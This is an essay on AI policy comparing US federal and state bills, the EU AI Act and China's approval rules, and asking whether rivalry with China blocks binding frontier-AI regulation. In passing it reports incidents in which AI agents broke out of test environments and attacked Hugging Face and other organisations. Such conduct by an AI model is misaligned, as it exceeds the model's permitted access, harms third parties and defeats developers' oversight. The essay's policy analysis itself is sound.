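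Newsom may also have thought the danger was remote. In 2024 no agents had broken out of a frontier developer's systems and attacked another company, so the benefit of a rule, B, looked smaller than it does now. His veto suggests that a government can refuse a strict rule even when R isn't large, but it doesn't prove that the companies' influence, D, was large, because a small B could also explain the veto.

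A state also has more reason than a national government to worry that companies will leave. Companies can move from California to Texas much more easily than from the United States to another country, especially when they depend on American chips, data centers and capital. A Congress unworried by China might therefore accept powers that a governor would refuse. The states' record does not rule this out, but it contains no example of it.

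The dividing line may also be moving. Illinois has enacted the independent audits that California dropped, so disclosure is no longer the most that a state will require. At an October hearing, Californian legislators questioned company executives and called for a broader set of safeguards, as Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. If they pass a bill with a shutdown duty and liability, and the governor signs it while the rivalry continues, the attack on Hugging Face will have led to requirements that two years of argument about hypothetical risks could not secure.

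## Federal rules in Washington while relations with China warmed

Unlike governors, presidents have to deal with China's government. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met four times between October 2025 and November 2026, and relations between their countries warmed. If fear of China keeps binding rules out of federal law, Washington should have become more willing to adopt them over that period. The test is imperfect because stronger models, attacks by AI agents and an election could also have changed officials' minds.

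| Period | Relations with China | Federal AI rules | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | Trade truce | Presidential order against state AI laws | |
| April 2026 | | White House begins to take AI's dangers more seriously | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |
| May and June | Beijing summit | Voluntary testing order; letter that takes two Anthropic models offline; House draft bill | |
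| July | | First FRONTIER Act | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack; Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| September | Washington summit | Accord with six companies; Senate talks stall | Amodei calls for a slowdown |
| November | Shenzhen summit | Outline of the SAFE AI Act | Democrats win Congress |
| Early December | | Text of SAFE, MONITOR and a revised FRONTIER Act | Hearings on Nvidia chips diverted to China |

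### A truce mostly about trade

Trump and Xi agreed on the truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. The United States cut some tariffs, and China postponed new limits on exports of rare earths, metals needed for electronics and weapons. The first two summits of 2026 extended the truce to 10 January 2027 and produced a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Xi that with the two of them in charge "we are never going to have a problem".

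The main results on AI came in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count, or what either side would have to tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

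The improvement in relations largely did not extend to chips. In December 2025, Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its more advanced chips, to approved Chinese customers. But by the time of the Shenzhen summit, American restrictions on advanced AI chips were causing new tension, and Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. The consultant George Chen told Ng that progress was much easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls.

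None of this did much to reduce R, the harm a government expects from falling behind. Lower tariffs make a trade war less likely, but they do not slow Moonshot or DeepSeek. Trump's statements suggest his estimate of R barely changed. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that on the day he received Xi at the White House, he was still arguing for unfettered development to keep America's edge, and he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is".

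Xi sounded more open to limits and spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". That does not necessarily reassure Americans who worry about their country's lead over China, because a country that is behind has more to gain from limits on both countries.

### The long fight over state laws

In 2025 federal politicians were trying to remove AI rules. That May, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains how the Senate Commerce Committee tried to make the moratorium comply with a rule that keeps unrelated policies out of such bills. The committee tied it to broadband funding, so states that wanted the money would have to follow the moratorium.

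On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters had argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China. American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent that April. If fear of China decided how senators vote on AI, the moratorium should have won more votes. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove it, wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians.

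The White House kept trying to curb state AI laws after the truce. On 11 December 2025, six weeks after meeting Xi, Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over those laws. The order also put some of the states' broadband money at risk. In it, Trump described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. Five House Democrats responded with a bill to repeal the order, according to *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*, from the Office of Rep. Don Beyer. Two of them, Beyer and Sara Jacobs, later co-wrote the SAFE AI Act.

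By June 2026 some members of Congress were offering federal rules in exchange for preemption. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected it the same day, complaining in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The legal researcher Charlie Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks its preemption would have made it do more harm than good. The White House, by contrast, was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

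Obernolte and Trahan then took out the parts on frontier oversight and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this took seven weeks, fast for Congress. The new bill would have displaced state laws only on the catastrophic risks it covered. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, that change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft. The office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's, and defines higher tiers of developers by their AI spending over the previous three years.

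The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as still pending there. Better relations with China would not have settled the dispute that had held up the June draft, which was mostly over how much power states should give up and in return for how much federal protection.

### Talks and an accord in September

The Senate came closer to a deal in September, but time was short. On the 13th, Schiff (2026) asked in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". The next day, Stan reported that the negotiators planned to pair preemption with new safety duties. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone.

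That same day a coalition of advocacy groups told the Senate's leaders that it would not trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. The signers included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation posted (ARI, 2026), they asked for standards written and enforced by the government and for compulsory independent audits. They also wanted Congress to let states go further.

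Xi visited the following week and left on 26 September. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not manage to introduce a joint bill before the election. The same day, the White House had its six companies sign the voluntary accord.

A government could adopt a measure like the accord at any level of rivalry, because doing so gives up almost none of the country's lead. The accord's timing, three days after Xi left, is therefore weak evidence that China is the main obstacle. No law penalises a company that misses the December deadline for hiring auditors. The coalition had already objected in its letter that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

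A law also faced obstacles other than company opposition. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) shows that a leading developer had endorsed mandatory outside audits that same month, but the Senate still had an election coming and no agreement on state law.

### The SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER Acts

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published their outline on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The bill's draft text followed on 2 December, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. Meanwhile, Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The table compares their main provisions.

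| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What can be blocked | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency halts | Any release without approval | Dangerous models |
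| Federal safety standards | Binding | Approval needed before release | None that bind |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Hashim and colleagues, who compared the bills for Transformer, think MONITOR would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Unlike the current informal approvals, a statute would bind officials as well as companies, so it may appeal less to a president who likes to decide case by case.

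FRONTIER prescribes the least. Without binding standards, a developer would have less idea beforehand of what might get its model blocked.

SAFE is the only one that directly limits how fast companies use AI to build better AI. It would let CAISI limit the growth of capabilities and require a company to keep a set level of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think the oversight requirement would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

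Apart from the emergency powers, most of SAFE's provisions would take effect only 18 months after signing. They would start in October 2028 if Trump signed SAFE in April 2027, and after his term ended if he signed it after July 2027. Until then, the secretary could halt a model but would lack most of the testing that should inform the decision.

These bills also have very little time, because the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, so the December texts are best read as opening positions for the next Congress.

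### A Democratic Congress and the president's veto

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms and will choose which bills the committees consider once they take over in January. Maria Cantwell, who wants new rules, is next in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee in place of Ted Cruz, who wants developers to outrun China. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes six principles she proposed in October for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. Her objections to the 2022 privacy bill suggest she could also oppose a weak AI bill.

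Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, a tactic that lets a minority prevent a final vote. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, assuming everyone voted. Even with control of Congress, Democrats would need many Republican votes to do that.

The threat of a veto affects what Congress can write. Trump has spent a year trying to override state AI laws, and would presumably want preemption in return for signing safety rules. Democrats offered three years of preemption in June and a narrower version in July, but none of the December bills displaces stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, but it also makes a deal with Trump harder.

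SAFE has one Republican sponsor. FRONTIER had three in July, but the revised version has none, although Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte. In an op-ed for Transformer, Nathaniel Moran, a Republican House member, argues that to win in 2028 his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. Warmer relations with China have not brought the votes for federal rules, but the next election could if enough Republicans agree with him.

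### How often officials cited China

In their public statements, opponents of new rules mentioned China much more often than supporters did.

| Official | Position | Reasons | Cited China or other rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, September | Against new curbs | Keeping the lead; the feared harms won't happen | Yes |
| Mike Johnson, September | Against a moratorium | Keeping the lead; companies can regulate themselves | Yes |
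| JD Vance, September | Suspicious of rules companies request, open to others | Companies may use rules for themselves; staying ahead of China | Yes |
| Erin Houchin, July | For the FRONTIER Act | A model's escape; staying ahead of adversaries | Yes |
| Sara Jacobs, November | For SAFE | Companies police themselves while their models hack others | No |
| Celeste Maloy, November | For SAFE | Developers should show they have done their homework | No |
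| Don Beyer, November | For SAFE | Recent incidents and experts' warnings | No |

All three sceptics mentioned the contest with China, but each also had another reason. Of the four supporters, only Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned foreign rivals, citing them as a reason to act in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, is the source for the SAFE sponsors' words. In it, Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments".

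Seven politicians are not a representative sample of Congress, and people choose the reasons they expect to persuade others. Still, the SAFE sponsors talked about hacking, and if rivalry had been the main thing holding them back, we might expect them to mention that it had eased.

The administration's broader case against strict rules is also only partly about China. An article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu on a bipartisan "kill switch" bill describes the administration's argument as a concern for American competitiveness. CSIS attributes federal opposition to state AI laws to fear of overregulation and its effect on development, a fear that a free-market politician could have even if the United States had no foreign rival.

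### What changed minds in 2026

The timing is some evidence against the idea that warmer relations made the White House more cautious about AI. Bullock dates the administration's change of tone to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. That was more than five months after the truce began. During those months, by his account, officials mostly dismissed the national security risks of AI and tried to override state safety laws.

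Arguments about China still influenced federal AI policy after the Beijing summit in May. Within weeks, they had helped shorten the testing period in Trump's executive order, and fear of Chinese military intelligence was one reason for the letter to Anthropic.

The Hugging Face attack probably explains only part of what Congress did. OpenAI disclosed it two days before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had already been rewriting for weeks. The attack better explains the stronger bills in December, since Jacobs and Beyer cite such incidents. But those bills also followed an election, and by then the newest models were more capable than those of the summer, so the exact share of each cause can't be determined.

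Alarm about AI may also have led to both the thaw and the bills, in which case the two would appear together even if neither helped the other. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to that statement. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop their successors. At the September summit, Trump and Xi for the first time jointly addressed warnings that AI might threaten humanity.

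A year of summits and tariff cuts can't show much about whether rivalry with China or domestic politics was the main obstacle to a binding federal law. To illustrate with guessed percentages, suppose someone began the period thinking the two were equally likely. If China was the main obstacle, a partial thaw might still have had only a 20 percent chance of producing a law by December 2026, because Congress is slow. If domestic politics was the main obstacle, the chance might have been 5 percent. The absence of a law should then lower this person's confidence that China was the main obstacle from 50 percent to about 46. After a verified agreement to limit training, the 20 percent chance might have been 70 percent, and the absence of a law would have lowered that confidence to 24 percent.

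The thaw may also have helped the House bills, though nobody can observe this effect. If relations in July had been as bad as they were in the spring of 2025, Kimi K3 might have caused more panic and the bills might have stalled.

The China explanation fits the first week of December less well. In House and Senate hearings, members of both parties attacked Huang over the chips that had reached China. That same week, members of Congress published the strongest AI safety bills they had yet written. The timing suggests that hostility to China did not make safety rules unthinkable in Congress, though the fiercest critics of China may not have written the bills, and none of the bills has passed.

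## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models and the pressure to delay them

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress is still drafting. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, puts binding duties on the developers of frontier models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore them. The EU is not racing China for military AI, and the Act exempts systems built only for military or defense use, so there is little basis for objecting that it would hold back Europe's armies. European governments worry about Russia and about depending on American technology. But if fear of losing a military race is the main reason governments regulate developers lightly, the EU should have had little reason to relax its rules.

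### Duties for the largest models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning capabilities strong enough to cause harm across the EU. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume this risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens uses about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

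A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add a smaller model that it considers equally capable. The Commission can also change the threshold itself, unless Parliament or the member states object. Its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. Companies could therefore still win a large relaxation without a new law.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the text of the heavier duties. A provider must evaluate its model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce risks from the model's development, sale or use. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The Act does not require a licence, so a company that meets these duties can release its model without waiting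 for approval.

These duties are worded generally, and a Code of Practice written by independent experts gives the details. Its safety chapter requires companies to examine four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk and must not release a model that exceeds it. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

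Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the first list of signatories to the Code in August 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the rules stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. No leading Chinese developer was on the list. Signing is voluntary, but a company that stays out must still meet the duties and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so. The White House accord, by contrast, is not backed by law.

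### Fines, recalls and a year of questions

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent is about 11 days' revenue. At November's revenue rates, that would be $2.4 billion for Anthropic and $2.1 billion for OpenAI, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. But the Act counts turnover in the preceding financial year, which favors companies that grow quickly. If a company's revenue has quadrupled since then, the largest fine is 0.75 percent of its current annual revenue.

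The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93. A company that refuses risks the same fine, whereas defying the American officials who wrote to Anthropic in June could have led to prison. A European recall would also leave the company free to keep using the model in California. The European rules give both European and American companies protections that Anthropic lacked. The Commission must show a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

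The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after officials received their powers, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

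Under the Act, OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack, Euractiv reports, although Californian officials had decided it fell below their law's reporting threshold. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to get their advanced models under control. He warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

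OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report (cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November it had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

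Any investigation will have to deal with an exemption. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models during a test, which is close to what the exemption describes. But providers must also assess risks that arise from a model's development, and this duty would mean little if it began only at release. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

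According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules cover some models that a company uses internally, if they are essential to a product it provides to others. Depending on how this condition is interpreted, it might cover a model that writes the code for its own successor. If it does not, a developer can keep its strongest model in-house and use it to race without any obligations under the EU rules.

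### Pressure from industry and from Washington

The companies began their campaign before the Act became law. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead. The French start-up Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha had lobbied against such rules. A compromise that December kept binding rules and set a threshold that OpenAI's GPT-4 was thought to exceed but Mistral's models did not. Europe's largest governments thus tried to drop the rules when they believed they had frontier companies of their own to protect.

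The argument broadened in September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness. He warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in advanced technology, and counted around 100 laws aimed at the technology sector and more than 270 regulators active in digital markets. Nearly 30 percent of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that grew to be worth over $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Draghi treated China as an economic competitor and called for growth and investment in response.

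In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on both the duties for general-purpose models, due to take effect the next month, and those for high-risk systems. Regnier answered that there would be no stop, no grace period and no pause. In September Draghi said the Code had clarified developers' responsibilities, and he asked to delay only the rules for high-risk systems, until their drawbacks were better understood.

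The Trump administration also put pressure on the EU. In April 2025 its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code, according to Bloomberg. In August President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel to changes in the EU's digital laws. Most of these complaints concerned digital taxes, social media and competition law, so it is hard to say how much they affected the AI Act.

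Rivalry with China may have influenced Europe indirectly through pressure from Washington, which wanted American companies unhindered partly so that the United States would win the AI race. Better relations between the United States and China might therefore make American officials less hostile to European rules. But American officials were complaining about European digital taxes and privacy law years before they talked of an AI race.

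### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

On 19 November 2025, four and a half months after Regnier ruled out a pause, the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems, which are AI systems used in sensitive areas such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus package. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that companies and member states had complained about the pace, and that the technical standards needed to show compliance were not ready.

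The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to begin once the standards were available, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system. Parliament and the member states fixed the start at those latest dates, giving companies the longest delay the Commission's proposal allowed. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The amendments had moved separately from the rest of the package because they had to take effect before the old deadline of 2 August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They took effect on 27 July.

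| Duty or power | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's power to fine providers of these models | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Compliance for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | No change |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
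| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Supervised testing schemes ("sandboxes") in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

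Reports that the EU "delayed the AI Act" are therefore misleading about frontier developers. HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* points out that the package did not loosen the rules for general-purpose models, despite some providers' hopes. Providers did have a year in which the duties applied and the Commission could not fine them, but legislators had written that year into the original Act in 2024.

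Not all of the Omnibus's changes relaxed the rules. It added the new ban and, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, clarified that the AI Office supervises many products that a developer builds on its own model. It also gave existing systems extra time to start marking AI-generated content, but less than the Commission had proposed.

### Competition between jurisdictions

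A government may regulate companies lightly because it wants them to build data centers on its territory, or because it fears they will withhold products from its citizens. Allies such as France and Britain can compete for the same data center, and no treaty between Washington and Beijing would stop them.

In the condition B > R + D, R, the loss from falling behind a rival state, therefore has an economic part as well as a military one. In the earlier example, where B was 5, R was 4 and D was 2, R had to fall below 3 before the government would act. Suppose that 3 of R's 4 points come from fear of losing investment and only 1 from fear of another country's weapons. If the military rivalry disappears, R falls to 3, and the government still does not act because R + D equals B.

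Europe has partly solved this problem within its own borders. Germany cannot attract a developer from France by offering weaker rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission enforces the same duties in all 27 countries. Member states accepted an authority above them, but the United States and China have no such authority over them. The EU also still competes with Britain and Texas, where the Commission has no power.

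The AI Act covers anyone who places a model on the European market, so a company can't escape it by moving its headquarters abroad. The start-ups that Draghi counted took jobs and tax revenue with them, but would still have to comply to sell in Europe. For Anthropic and OpenAI, which are already based in California, leaving would mean giving up European customers. A developer that earned 20 percent of its revenue in Europe would give up that revenue every year to avoid the cost of compliance and fines of at most 3 percent of revenue. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

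Because the European market is large, its rules can spread beyond Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, described in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) how companies often follow EU rules everywhere because a separate European product would cost more. Some of the AI duties should work this way. A developer that protects its model's weights from theft to comply with EU rules also protects the model it sells in the United States. But a developer can also launch in the United States first and prepare for Europe afterwards, in which case the European rules will hardly slow the race.

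### Products that came late to Europe

Holding back one product costs a company much less than leaving, so it is a more believable threat. Companies have done this several times.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Main reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy regulators' concerns |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excluded users based in the EU | "Unpredictable" European regulation, including privacy law |
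| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | April 2025 | Digital competition law |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | No detailed reason |

All four products came out before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. The companies mostly blamed privacy and competition law for the delays, though Meta may also have had the Act in mind. Three of the delays lasted between two and six months. That is a nuisance for European businesses, but it would be a small loss if the rules prevented a serious accident.

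European customers suddenly lost a frontier model in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 to comply with the American export order. A government that weakens its own rules to keep access to American models can still lose that access because of a decision in Washington.

### Who got the delay

The official explanation for the Omnibus, that the standards were late, is true but incomplete. The Code of Practice also came out more than two months late, only three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began, but the Commission let those duties start on time.

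The high-risk duties affect banks, hospitals, employers and manufacturers across Europe, while the duties on the largest models affect a handful of developers, most of them American. The companies that wrote to the Commission in July 2025 asked it to pause both, but they got only a delay to the high-risk duties, the delay that helped European business most. If American pressure had been decisive, the duties on the largest models would probably have been delayed first.

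Concerns about economic competitiveness were therefore enough to slow some of Europe's rules without any military race. That supports the view that domestic obstacles to regulation would outlast the rivalry between the United States and China. Yet Europe also passed binding rules for frontier models and kept them on schedule, so economic pressure doesn't always block or delay regulation. The attempt to protect Mistral in 2023 suggests that Europe would have found this harder if a company like Anthropic or OpenAI had been based in Paris.

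Enforcing the rules may be harder than passing them was, partly because only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. The Commission also has to expect retaliation. In December 2025 it fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the United States soon barred entry to a former commissioner who had championed that law. The Commission nevertheless opened another investigation of X in January 2026, over sexualised images made with Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would be the first under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the United States could treat it as a trade dispute even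 if its relations with China were good.

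## China's registration and approval rules for generative AI

China competes with the United States in AI far more directly than Europe does, yet it requires developers to get official clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no government will restrict its companies while a rival might overtake them. But the government designed the procedure largely to control what chatbots say, so its relevance to American safety bills depends on what the rules cover.

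### From an algorithm registry to clearance before launch

The procedure grew out of rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos or news stories people see. Since March 2022, companies whose algorithms can influence public opinion have had to enter them in a registry at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and chief online censor. They must describe how they trained the algorithm and assess its security. Rules on deepfakes have used the same registry since January 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) compares the registry to scaffolding because officials can build each new regulation on it.

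China responded quickly to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. In July, it and six other government bodies issued the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The measures took effect on 15 August and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any popular chatbot could, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm.

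In practice, a company makes two applications, entering its algorithm in the central registry and filing the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The provincial office examines the service before the central CAC completes the filing. A product that only calls on a model someone else has already filed needs a simpler registration, which local offices handle themselves, according to Digital Policy Alert. Once the product is live, it must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

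By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) reports that only 64 services had filed by December 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 at the end of 2025, so officials have since cleared about 50 services a month. Foreign companies also file. A headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple's AI service completed filing for iPads and laptops in November. The CAC's notice doesn't give the number of failed applications, so its totals cannot show how strict officials are.

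### Two thousand test questions

China's cybersecurity standards committee described the security assessment in a February 2024 technical document, and a national standard that builds on that document took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values" and include content that undermines state power or harms the country's image. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

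The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000, and must find 90 percent of the answers acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample from a second set, made up of questions it should not answer. A third set covers sensitive subjects that the model should discuss, such as Chinese history and religion. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these questions, so a developer can't pass by making it decline every awkward question. The developer must also sample its training data and avoid any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful.

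Officials run their own tests. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company had failed the first time without being given a clear reason, asked other companies for advice, and needed months to pass. So a developer could not be sure what officials wanted, even though the pass marks were published.

A 90 percent pass mark may be reasonable for offensive or inaccurate answers, but it would be useless for the most dangerous requests, because a model that explained how to make a pathogen one time in ten would be a disaster. The 2024 document advised developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

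### What the 2023 draft lost

The final Measures were much milder than the April draft, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) put into English in *Translation*.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Apparently covered | Exempt if no service reaches the public |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
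| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Provider must take steps to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure its truth and accuracy | Provider must take steps to improve them |
| Forbidden output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Correct promptly, with no fixed deadline |
| Separate fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) | None |

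The research exemption may be a smaller concession than it looks. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, noted in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* that most of the draft's clauses applied only to providers of products and services. In Chinese, the sentence on scope can also mean that the rules covered development only when it led to a public service.

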